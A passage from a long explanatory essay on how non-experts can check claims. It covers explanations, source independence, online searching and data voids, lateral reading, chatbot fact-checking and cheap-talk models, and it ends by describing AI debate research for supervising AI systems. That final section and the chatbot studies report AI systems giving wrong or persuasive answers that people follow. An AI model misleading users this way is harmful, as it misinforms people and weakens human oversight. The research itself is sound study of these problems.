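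The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only 16 people. They also describe ChatGPT as it was in the summer of 2023 and shouldn't be applied to current systems. A more accurate model would give fewer wrong explanations. But if it also contradicted itself less often, people would lose the clue that helped them most, and the remaining errors could be harder to catch.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

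Explanations often fail to stop people from accepting wrong answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that this is because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. Many earlier experiments used explanations that took about as much effort to check as doing the task unaided, so participants had little reason to use them.

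To test this, the researchers ran five studies with a total of 731 participants. Each participant had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The researchers measured how often participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

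The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium-sized mazes. In large mazes, which are hard to solve unaided, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and gave more correct answers overall. They could follow the route and look for a wall blocking it, rather than having to find their own way out.

The same information was much less useful as a list of directions, such as "left, left, up, right", which participants had to trace on the maze themselves. They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation. When the researchers made the error obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate may not be zero.

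In a further study, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer rather than one cent. This supports the idea that people decide how much to check. If they simply trusted whatever came with a reason, it would be hard to explain this result, or why the written directions did not make people more trusting than a bare suggestion did.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case because everybody can recognise a wall, and a wrong route always went through one. The explanation therefore included the evidence against it. Finding that evidence took patience but no background knowledge, though a liar would hide it. The false explanations of headlines made claims about people and events, which readers could only compare with what they already knew or could find out.

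### When checking is worth the effort

An explanation that a listener can't check can persuade him and also stop him from checking the claim in other ways. Suppose Colin thinks there is a 10% chance that the engine needs a £1,000 repair, and a mechanic would charge £80 to inspect it. His expected loss is £100, so the inspection is worth paying for. The seller then gives him a long account of how water vapour behaves in cold exhausts. Colin can't fault it, and his estimate of the risk falls to 5%. His expected loss is now £50, so he buys the car without an inspection.

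Suppose the seller instead names a garage that he says fitted new piston rings in March. Colin's doubts may shrink just as much. But phoning the garage would take time worth perhaps £5 to him, and if the call exposed the lie four times out of five, it would save him an average of £40. He should make the call, even though he knows no more about piston rings than about water vapour.

This difference in effort accounts for most of the results. An explanation helps a listener catch a false claim when checking the explanation takes less work than checking the claim and can reveal that the claim is false. The highlighted route met this condition in large mazes but not in small ones, which were already easy to solve. The written directions didn't meet it because they were so laborious to follow. ChatGPT's explanations met it only when they contained an obvious contradiction. For most readers, checking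 the reasons given for a false headline would have taken at least as much work as checking the headline.

The condition doesn't explain why uncheckable reasons made false headlines more believable but not false trivia or wrong exits. That difference depends on how much people believe a claim without an explanation, and on whether they take an explanation as a sign that the speaker knows the subject.

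How hard it is to check an explanation also depends on the listener. Ruth can immediately reject the story about water vapour. Colin would have to pay somebody like her to check it, unless one of the seller's reasons was about something Colin had seen himself, such as the car going past the day before.

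## When do several sources count as independent?

Colin needs an honest garage to check the seller's story, and three neighbours recommend the same one. Suppose each neighbour would call the garage honest with probability 0.8 if it is honest and 0.2 if it is not. Colin starts at even odds. One recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and raises his probability that the garage is honest to 80%.

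If the neighbours formed their opinions independently, Colin can multiply the three ratios to get 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and he should be 98.5% sure. But perhaps two of them have never used the garage and are repeating what the third told them. Agreement between sources is evidence only to the extent that they could have disagreed, and these two would have agreed with her whatever the garage was like. Their reports therefore add nothing, and Colin should stay at 80%.

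Colin may not know which of these is true. If he thinks there is an even chance of either, he has to work out how probable the three recommendations are in each case:

- If the garage is honest, the probability is 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.656.
- If it is dishonest, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.104.

The likelihood ratio is 6.3, which gives him a probability of 86%. This is much closer to 80% than to 98.5% because agreement is a sign of copying. Independent neighbours sometimes disagree, which copies never do, so hearing three recommendations should raise Colin's estimate of the chance of copying from 50% to 66%.

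More neighbours would not help. If Colin thought there was an even chance that nine of ten neighbours would copy the first, and all ten then recommended the garage, he should be only 82% sure that it was honest. Ten independent neighbours would all recommend an honest garage only 11% of the time, so their agreement should make him 90% sure that nine had copied. Two neighbours whom he knew to be independent would make him 94% sure that the garage was honest.

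### How sources come to share their errors

Sources can share errors without copying one another. Colin's neighbours might never have discussed the garage but have all read the same flattering article in the local paper. If the article is wrong, all three neighbours are wrong too. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) cites a study of blogs that deny climate change. More than 80% of them relied on a single person, who claimed to be an expert on polar bears but had never done any relevant research.

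Shared training or a shared method can have the same effect. Suppose all three neighbours have used the garage, but each judged it by how friendly the man at the desk was. A dishonest garage can employ a friendly man, and he would mislead all three. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) gives the example of an intelligence agency that receives several reports of weapons of mass destruction. If the agency learns that all its sources used the same flawed approach, the reports no longer support one another as they seemed to.

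The neighbours might also share an interest, perhaps because the garage gives them a discount for every customer they send. People seem to make some allowance for such shared interests. In six experiments with 1,197 UK participants, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025, *How wise is the crowd*) found that people took agreement as a sign that informants were accurate and competent, but less so when the informants were systematically biased.

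Finally, somebody may have selected which sources Colin hears. Suppose the garage gives him the phone numbers of three satisfied customers. They have never met, they gain nothing by praising the garage, and each is as accurate as the neighbours. But the garage had asked ten customers and passed on three who liked it. An honest garage could almost always find three, and a dishonest one could do so 32% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 3, so Colin should be 76% sure that the garage is honest, which is less sure than if he had picked one customer himself and that customer had praised it.

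### Sources with a shared background

Most real sources are only partly independent of one another. Bovens and Hartmann extended their model to cover sources whose reliability depends partly on something they share, such as where they trained. As in the single-source version, a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random.

Suppose three economists predict a stock market crash. A listener gives the crash a prior of 30% and thinks each economist has a 50% chance of being reliable. If their reliabilities are independent, each prediction has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the listener's belief in the crash rises to 56%, 79% and then 92%. Trust in the first economist drops from 50% to 38% after her prediction, because the listener thought a crash was unlikely. It then rises to 53% and 61% as the other two agree with her.

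Now suppose that all three went to the same school, which is equally likely to be good or bad. A good school's graduates are reliable 80% of the time and a bad school's 20% of the time. Each economist, taken alone, still has a 50% chance of being reliable, but if one is unreliable the others probably are too. The probability of three predictions is the average over the two kinds of school:

- If a crash is coming, it is (0.9³ + 0.6³) / 2 = 0.4725.
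- If no crash is coming, it is (0.1³ + 0.4³) / 2 = 0.0325.

The likelihood ratio for all three predictions is now about 15 instead of 27, and belief in the crash should be 86% instead of 92%. The second and third economists still add something, unlike neighbours who only copy. (The figures for the schools are invented.)

Madsen and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs change in these directions. In each of two experiments, 100 participants read that three economists predicted a crash within six months, and that three biologists predicted growth in Norway's salmon population. Participants initially thought the crash was about 30% likely and the salmon growth about 80% likely. As the model predicts, they trusted the first economist less after her prediction and more after others agreed with her.

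Participants then learned that the economists had all attended the same school. In the first experiment they also learned whether the school had a good or a bad reputation, and belief in the crash fell more when the reputation was bad. This doesn't really test how people treat dependence, because in the model the economists' remaining errors are independent once a listener knows how good the school is, and news of a good school should make the crash more believable.

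The second experiment did not specify the school's quality. Madsen and colleagues told 51 participants that the experts had attended the same school and 49 that they had attended different ones. They report the results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if there was a real change than if there was none. For belief in the crash, the factor was 23 in the "same school" group, which lowered its estimates, and 0.22 in the other group, which is evidence of no change. For the salmon, the factors were 1,622 and 0.3 respectively. However, a direct comparison of the two groups showed a clear difference only on the salmon question.

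Trust in the experts also fell in the "same school" group, and Madsen and colleagues count this as support for the model. But under the model, trust should not always fall. In the example above, learning about the school would raise trust in the first economist from 61% to 66%, because three matching predictions suggest a good school. With a prior of 5%, trust would fall from 39% to 33%. The drop in belief is therefore better evidence that participants understood the dependence, though it doesn't show whether they adjusted by the right amount, only that they did so in the right direction.

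### The illusion of consensus

The participants in those experiments read a statement about what the experts had in common. Yousif and colleagues tested what people do when they have to work this out themselves. In the first of five experiments, each with 240 participants, one group read four articles arguing that Japan's economy would keep improving and one arguing that it would not. Each article cited a different expert. A second group read the same articles, but the four positive ones all cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the economy would improve.

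The second group's ratings were 13 points higher than the third's, and almost as high as those of people who had heard from four experts. The two groups' ratings should have been about the same, because both groups had heard from one expert on each side. The table gives the increase over the group that read one article on each side.

| Experiment | Four sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
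| News articles about Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax policy | 12 points | 11 points |
| News articles, with participants naming the sources before rating | 14 points | 11 points |
| News articles, only participants who had called separate sources more believable | 20 points | 14 points |
| News articles about a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

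Inattention doesn't explain these results. Participants were good at picking out the experts' names from a list, and the effect remained among those who made no mistakes. They also didn't all think repetition was as good as corroboration. In the fourth experiment, half the participants said beforehand that articles citing different sources would be more believable than articles citing the same one. Yet these participants' ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the two.

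That does not show that the difference was zero. The statistics for the fourth experiment imply a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the observed 6-point gap could be real. The margin in the first experiment was about 6 points. The evidence that repeating one source raised belief is much clearer, since this happened in all four experiments about economics.

Some of this may be reasonable, because four journalists who all quote the same economist may each have looked for the best one. To make this less likely, Yousif and colleagues used essays by students, who can't judge economists well but might still choose the most persuasive source. Alternatively, participants may have given four economists too little credit because they suspected the economists of using the same data.

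By contrast, anyone at the school could have seen the bear, and four witnesses are obviously better evidence than one witness quoted in four newspapers. Participants recognized this and gave the repeated witness little extra weight.

### When people notice the difference

UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes experiments at the University of New South Wales that tested whether doubts about the economists' independence explained the illusion. Saoirse Connor Desai, Brett Hayes and a colleague repeated the study with a tax policy but told some participants that the different sources had used different data and methods. These participants found several sources more convincing than one repeated source.

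The researchers then showed 200 people invented Twitter posts about an election in a fictional country. Some posts cited different polling companies and made clear that each had collected its own data. Others all cited the same company. People again gave more weight to separate polls, as did the 365 participants in a further experiment. But they did not completely discount the repeated poll. Repetition may have made the claim more familiar, or people may have assumed that everyone cited that company because it was the best.

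Polls are an easy case, since most people know what a poll measures and why two are better than one. *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2022) covers claims on 12 more varied topics, such as whether narcissists are more politically engaged. Participants saw four Twitter users share news reports. In the first two experiments, it made no difference whether the users shared four reports of different research or the same report four times. Participants gave more weight to separate sources only in a third experiment, where each user explained how the source had persuaded them, and the effect was very small.

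An average can also hide differences between people. In *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024) had each participant judge 60 claims, enough to analyse people individually. Only about a third were affected by whether the posts shared a source. Of these, three quarters found separate sources more persuasive, and the rest found a shared source more persuasive, to the same degree. People in the smaller group may reason that a source must be good if it has convinced four people.

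People may also need to see more repetition before they discount it. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) had participants read one post for and one against genetically modified crops, then nine more in favour, in three batches. After the first batch, confidence had risen about equally whether the posts cited different experts or the same one. After that, it kept rising when the posts cited different experts but levelled off when they cited the same one. A second experiment found the same pattern with posts against the crops.

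By that point, the repeated expert had already gained more influence than one opinion deserves. The researchers also excluded people who didn't recognise that they had read about the same expert each time, so the results describe only readers who noticed the repetition. A reader who scrolls past the names might keep counting each post as a new opinion.

People can also prefer an independent source without giving it more weight. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025) asked 465 people to imagine investigating a warehouse fire that one expert had already reported as arson. Participants could choose to hear from a second expert who had read that report or one who had not, and most chose the one who had not. But when they read the conclusions of both of these experts, the independent one did not change their beliefs more than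 the other did. This may be partly because participants had to judge the second of these two conclusions while imagining that they had never seen the first.

Their preference would not always be right, either. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dependencies in evidential reports* that a dependent report is not always redundant. An expert who has read another expert's report of arson and still disagrees may have found a mistake in it, while one who hasn't read it may not know about the oil-soaked rag that made the first expert suspect arson.

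### Judging independence without expertise

People who know little about a subject usually know little about its sources too. Ruth may know that two garages have the same owner, or that mechanics who use a certain test tend to miss worn piston rings. Colin would count the two garages, or two such tests, as independent sources. He could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss independent experts as merely repeating one another. Madsen and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks official sources on climate change depend on one another while amateur investigators on the internet work independently. Such a person will give the amateurs more weight.

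A person can recognise some signs of dependence without knowing the subject. Colin can ask each neighbour how they know that the garage is honest. If two of them mention the third, or all three mention the newspaper, he has one source. If they have all used the garage, he can ask what impressed them. If all three describe the friendly man at the desk, their stories are much the same evidence.

A reader can trace the references in written sources back until they stop, and compare dates. A report can't have copied one that appeared later. In their experiments, Alister, Ransom and Perfors dated an expert's statement before the university studies so that the expert could not have relied on them.

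Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct details. Suppose one reviewer in 100 would misspell the garage's street in a particular way. Two independent reviewers would both make that mistake once in 10,000 times. If the second always copied the first, both would make it once in 100 times, so copying makes the shared misspelling 100 times more probable. Two correct spellings give Colin almost no evidence of copying, because careful reviewers would spell the street correctly anyway.

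Disagreement is useful for the same reason. If two neighbours praise the garage and the third calls it dishonest, they can't all be repeating one opinion. On the earlier figures, Colin should then be 80% sure that the garage is honest, as sure as he would be after three recommendations he knew to be copies of one opinion.

Colin can also ask who gains from a recommendation and who introduced him to the person making it. A neighbour might admit to the discount, and Colin already knows that the garage chose the three satisfied customers.

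None of these checks can prove that sources are independent. Someone who writes several fake reviews can vary the wording, and two experts may not realise that their training gave them the same blind spot. Colin can at least choose some of his sources himself, for instance by waiting outside the garage and asking the next three customers who leave. They probably don't know one another, and the garage didn't choose them. The man at the desk may still have charmed all three.

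## Does looking a claim up help?

In five experiments, people who searched online for information about false news stories became more likely to believe them. Many media-literacy campaigns recommend such searches, and most buyers would check a seller's claim this way rather than wait outside a garage to question its customers.

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) describes these experiments, run in the United States between 2019 and 2021. They used popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites. In most experiments, participants read an article within two or three days of publication, before sites such as Snopes were likely to have checked it. The researchers therefore paid professional fact-checkers to rate each article and used the most common verdict.

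In the first experiment, 3,006 people each judged three articles. The researchers asked a randomly chosen group to look online for evidence about each article's central claim before judging it. People in this group called a false or misleading article true about 36% of the time, compared with 30% in the group not asked to search.

In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had believed it switched to "false". The third experiment used the same articles at least three months later, to give fact-checks time to appear, and the fourth used articles about COVID-19. The fifth resembled the first but also recorded what people found.

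The table shows the effect of searching on the percentage of people who called an article true. The last column gives the resulting change in discernment.

| Experiment | False articles | True articles | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. As 2, months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
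| 4. As 2, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. Separate groups, recorded searches | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

Searching raised belief in false articles in every experiment, but it also tended to raise belief in true ones. Discernment, the ability to tell true news from false, fell only in the three experiments where people had given an answer before searching. The experiments show that searching often fails to expose a falsehood, but all these estimates have margins of error of several points, so they don't establish that searching reduces discernment.

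Some of the articles labelled false were also debatable. The fact-checkers often disagreed, and the effect was weaker for the articles they most agreed were false. When the researchers kept only articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments they re-analysed.

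The instructions may also have encouraged people to use poor evidence. Participants who found nothing from a source they trusted were told to look for the most relevant evidence from any source, even one they distrusted. But the effects were similar in a further experiment that left out some of the instructions.

### When the search leads back to the deceiver

In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Aslett and colleagues looked up the sites' scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate the reliability of news sites. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site in their results, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one.

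Searching raised people's belief in false articles when at least a tenth of their links led to unreliable sites. People whose first ten links all led to highly rated sites believed the false articles no more than people who hadn't searched. This fits the idea that bad results mislead people, but doesn't prove it, because participants chose their own search terms, and those who got bad results may have been easier to mislead anyway.

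Seeing an unreliable site in the results should have made people more doubtful of the article. Such a site was about 2.5 times as likely to appear if the article was false, so someone who was 50% sure the article was true should have dropped to 28%. But readers who don't know which sites are unreliable can't make this inference, and the site looks to them like a second source that agrees with the article.

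The search results depended heavily on what people typed. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. This is partly because such searches often return the original article, but the figures were still 57% and 18% excluding that article. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to search this way.

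One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Unreliable sites appeared in the results of 63% of searches that included this phrase, but in none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". Reliable outlets had written about famine, but they had no reason to use the article's phrase.

Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, describe a data void as a search query for which few or no relevant pages exist, usually because people seldom search for it. The gap does little harm until breaking news or an unfamiliar phrase sends many people looking at once. Then whoever publishes first can fill the results. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls noticing people who built up material around new terms. They were trying to create "an ecology around the terms" that would draw readers in, rather than promising them one particular website.

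Suppose the seller had told Colin that the smoke was "exhaust bloom", a term a few dealers had made up. Colin would have searched for it and found four pages calling it harmless, all written by dealers. A search for "blue smoke when starting car" would have found thousands of pages by people with no stake in the sale, many of which mention burning oil. Ruth would have known to search for those words, but Colin would have used the seller's term because he knew no other.

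The four pages aren't independent either, since the dealers copied the term from one another. Aslett and colleagues note that low-quality news sites often reuse each other's stories in the same way.

Searching can work well when reliable pages are easy to find. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching online. Their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9, and they also found the speakers less credible. But they already doubted the videos before searching, which may have affected what they searched for and which results they believed.

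### Checking the source instead of the claim

Aslett and colleagues asked participants to find evidence about the claim, but a reader can also investigate who is making it. Professional fact-checkers leave an unfamiliar page to see what others say about its source. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) named this habit after the way fact-checkers move across browser tabs instead of reading down the page.

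Suppose one of Colin's results comes from the "National Institute for Exhaust Safety". The page has a crest and footnotes, and it calls bluish smoke normal. To read laterally, he would do the following:

1. He leaves the page after a quick look. He can't judge its argument about engines, so reading it closely would not help him much.
2. He opens a new tab and searches for the institute's name, not for the smoke.
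3. He looks through the results before opening any and chooses pages that the institute doesn't control. Wineburg and McGrew call this "click restraint".
4. He finds out who runs the institute and who pays for it. If it belongs to a group of used-car dealers, he looks for a better source on exhaust smoke.

Wineburg and McGrew watched ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites and search for information about social and political issues. The historians and students often fell for features that any website can copy. One task involved the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had split from the main American organisation of children's doctors over adoption by same-sex couples. According to MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, many historians judged the sites by things like fonts and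 footnotes, and several decided that the small group was more reputable than the main one.

The historians' training may have misled them. Editors and reviewers help keep citations reliable in academic publishing, so a footnote there is some evidence of quality, but a footnote on an unfamiliar website may be no evidence of quality at all. Digital Promise reports that the fact-checkers spent longer on search results than the other groups and judged sources most accurately.

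This comparison doesn't show how much the method helped, because fact-checkers evaluate websites for a living and probably recognise more organisations than historians do. Classroom trials can separate the method from this experience, but they need to test pupils on trustworthy sites as well as untrustworthy ones, because otherwise a course that taught pupils to distrust every website would look like a success.

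Lateral reading should still help in a data void, because a false story may be two days old while the site that published it has existed for years. A reader who can't find anything reliable about the story may find plenty about the site. If the site is also new, there may be nothing to find, but that is suspicious if the site calls itself a "national institute".

A reader who checks only the source will probably reject true stories that appear on unreliable sites. In Aslett and colleagues' experiments, searching for the claim raised belief in true articles from low-quality sites by 8 to 23 percentage points. It would be better to search for the claim in neutral words and then check the sources of the results.

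### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot that searches the web can do some of this work for the user by rephrasing the query, reading several pages and comparing them. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in the UK to research topics such as climate change and immigration, some with a search engine and others with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model.

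Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less. In the study's statistical model, researching a topic improved discernment by 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed this by 0.02. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search engine users. Searching helped here partly because people have written a great deal about these topics, whereas Aslett's participants were looking into stories that had often only just appeared.

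The research centre behind Aslett's experiments has since compared Google with Perplexity, an AI tool that retrieves current web pages before answering. Kylan Rutherford, one of the researchers, describes the results in Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*. In data voids, both tools made people more likely to believe false stories, but the increase was much smaller with Perplexity and almost disappeared among people who used it effectively. Those people may already have been better at judging news, and many Perplexity users also checked with Google, so the tool itself may not explain all of the difference.

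He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, measured what happens when a chatbot gives a wrong answer. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each one, and then rated their trust again. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 and searched the web. The researchers gave them a left-wing or right-wing slant, but the slant made little difference to how far people followed them.

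| Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, true headlines | Change in trust, false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, experiment 1 | +0.93 | −0.78 |
| Correct, experiment 2 | +1.09 | −0.85 |
| Wrong, experiment 1 | −0.96 | +0.45 |
| Wrong, experiment 2 | −1.02 | +0.27 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, participants followed its verdict about as much as they followed a correct one. They were more reluctant to follow a chatbot that called a false headline true, possibly because the false headlines seemed less plausible to them.

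The chatbots were right between 80% and 91% of the time, so they did far more good than harm overall. Based on the figures from the first experiment, a chatbot that was right nine times out of ten would raise discernment by about 1.4 points on average. That average doesn't help a reader who gets the wrong answer and can't tell. The test also favoured the chatbots, because the false headlines all came from fact-checking sites, which the chatbots were told to consult where possible. They would have no such page to consult for a lie that Colin hears in a car park.

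Other tests suggest that recent chatbots are fairly accurate on claims that are already circulating. *Althea* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, running GPT-5, correctly judged all ten claims in its test. Google's AI Mode got nine right, while Perplexity and ordinary Google results each got eight. Ten claims are too few to rank the tools. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and concluded that the chatbots did "surprisingly well".

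Chatbots may be most helpful to people who know least. *CANDY* (2025) compared how well people with four levels of education checked Chinese claims. On claims from before 2023, the least accurate group was right 58% of the time unaided and 79% with a language model. The most accurate group improved from 73% to 85%, so the gap shrank from 15 points to 6.

The model alone was right 78% of the time, so the least accurate group did hardly better than it would have by copying the model's answers, while the most accurate group seems to have corrected some of the model's mistakes. On newer claims, the model's accuracy fell to 71%, and the two groups reached 74% and 83% with its help. Education is only a rough proxy for knowledge of the subject, but the pattern is what one would expect if knowledge helps people catch errors.

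### Answers that people don't check

Many people see an AI answer without asking for one, because search engines place a summary above the links. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The attitudes of people who saw a summary were about a quarter of a standard deviation further towards its position than those of people who saw none.

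Summaries that stressed benefits influenced people more if they were less familiar with the issue. Summaries that stressed harms did not show this pattern, so familiarity offered at most partial protection. The experiment measured attitudes on questions that people reasonably dispute, so a change in attitude did not necessarily mean that anyone had been misled.

People can check a chatbot's answer, but they may not choose an independent source. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which 87% of participants used at least one checking tool, but some of them checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. Visiting more outside pages did not predict greater accuracy. Participants also agreed more often with a warm-mannered chatbot, specifically when its information was wrong.

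Asking the same system again can reveal that its answers are inconsistent. But if it got the answer from a dealer's page about exhaust bloom, it may well find that page again. Colin would learn more by opening the cited page and looking up who wrote it.

### Do warnings help people tell true from false?

Fact-checks can lower belief in true claims as well as false ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) re-analyses a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, who showed people political headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. The model identified 90% of the false headlines but confirmed only 15% of the true ones. It was unsure about 65% of the true headlines and called the other 20% false. DeVerna and colleagues found that these fact-checks did not necessarily make people better at judging headlines.

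In this case, an answer of "unsure" was evidence that a headline was true, though a reader might take it as a reason for doubt. The model gave that answer for 65% of true headlines and at most 10% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of at least 6.5. Someone who began at 50% should have become at least 87% sure that the headline was true. In both of He and colleagues' experiments, a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, but in one it also lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points.

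Warning labels have similar side effects. He and colleagues cite studies in which mistaken labels made people trust accurate stories less. They cite another in which people took a missing label as a sign that a false story was true. The second problem gets worse as labels become more common, because readers then have more reason to expect one on any false story.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 people who read a misleading article written by AI. An advance warning about AI-generated information lowered people's general trust in such information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article's false claims afterwards did so, but only the warning and the correction together removed its influence completely.

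The advice to search before believing had roughly the opposite effect in Aslett and colleagues' experiments, where it tended to raise belief in both true and false stories. Neither kind of advice identifies which stories to doubt. By contrast, if someone told Colin that blue smoke usually means burning oil, he would doubt this seller but could still believe one whose car gave off white steam.

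## Does hearing an informed opponent protect an uninformed listener?

The person most eager to tell Colin about blue smoke may be a rival seller who wants him to buy a different car. The rival knows engines but also has reasons to mislead Colin. Whether Colin gains from hearing both sellers depends largely on what they can prove.

### One speaker who can prove nothing

Economists call talk "cheap" if the speaker gives up nothing by saying it and the listener can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows how much such talk can convey when the speaker and listener want different things.

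Suppose the engine's condition is a number x between 0 (scrap) and 1 (perfect), and Colin thinks every value is equally likely. Colin wants his estimate to equal x. The seller wants it to be x + 0.1, high enough to help the sale but not so high that Colin comes back to complain. Each man's loss is the squared difference between Colin's estimate and the estimate that man wants, and each knows what the other wants.

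The seller can't convey the exact number. If Colin believed whatever figure he heard, a seller with an engine at 0.5 would say 0.6. If Colin allowed for this by subtracting 0.1, the seller would say 0.7, and so on. But the seller can honestly say whether x is below or above 0.3. Colin's best estimate is the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A seller whose engine is at exactly 0.3 wants Colin to estimate 0.4, and both estimates are 0.25 away from that. With a worse engine he prefers 0.15, and with a better one he prefers 0.65, so he has no reason to lie.

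No finer description would work. For the seller to be honest at the boundary between two ranges, the estimate he wants there must lie halfway between the middles of the ranges:

length of upper range = length of lower range + 4 × 0.1

Each range must therefore be 0.4 longer than the one below it. Two ranges fit, with lengths of 0.3 and 0.7, but three would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. If the seller wanted the estimate to be at least 0.25 too high, even two ranges would not fit, and Colin could learn nothing from him.

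A sophisticated listener is not misled on average, but he can't tell an engine at 0.35 from one at 0.95. His average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if he had heard nothing.

A naive listener takes the seller's words literally. The seller says x + 0.1, so the listener's estimate is 0.1 too high, or slightly less if the engine is nearly perfect. His average squared error is 0.009, lower than the sophisticated listener's, because the seller wants only a small exaggeration and gives him an exact figure. If the seller wanted the estimate to be 0.5 too high, the naive listener's average squared error would be 0.167, twice that of a listener who ignored the seller.

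Often the speaker doesn't know whether his listener is sophisticated or naive. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, found that speakers then exaggerate and listeners' decisions are biased, but the speakers convey more precise information than they would if every listener were sophisticated. One reason is that a speaker has to limit his exaggeration when he might be taken literally. Sophisticated listeners can correct for the exaggeration, but it biases naive listeners' decisions.

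### An opponent who can prove things

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that in the other main type of model, speakers can withhold information but can't lie, because the listener can verify what they disclose. In an experiment by the economist Marvin Deversi and his co-authors, speakers made vague claims that ruled out worse possibilities but not better ones, much as a seller might describe an engine at 0.5 as "at least 0.5". As a result, some listeners systematically overestimated the true value. Requiring speakers to be precise made them disclose less, but what they did disclose was easier to understand, and naive listeners benefited most.

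Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between such speakers brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a sophisticated, well-informed listener may not need competition. Ruth, for example, would take a missing compression test as bad news. Competition is not generally enough for a listener who lacks her knowledge, but it can be if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

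Suppose the car is worth £3,000, and Colin naively bases his estimate on whatever documents he has seen. The inspection certificate leads him to think it is worth £4,000. The rival wants this estimate to be as low as possible, so he produces the garage's report about the oil, and Colin's estimate falls to £2,500. Now the seller gains by producing the receipt for a new gearbox, which raises his estimate to £3,000. Colin doesn't need to know which documents are missing, because whenever his estimate is wrong, one of the two men would prefer the correct one and can show him the documents that support it.

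This argument depends on three conditions:

- Colin can verify the claims. If the men could only talk, the seller would call the car perfect and the rival would call it worthless, whatever its condition.
- Their interests conflict. If the rival also had a car that burned oil, he might prefer not to mention blue smoke.
- Both know the facts. A rival who had never heard of the garage's report couldn't produce it.

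### Judges who cannot read the story

AI safety researchers have tested a similar arrangement, because people may need to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) first tested this with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debating team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it, one of which was correct. The judge, who had not read the story, saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single advisor, whom the researchers assigned the wrong answer half the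 time. The researchers also ran both versions with GPT-4 in place of the debaters and the advisor.

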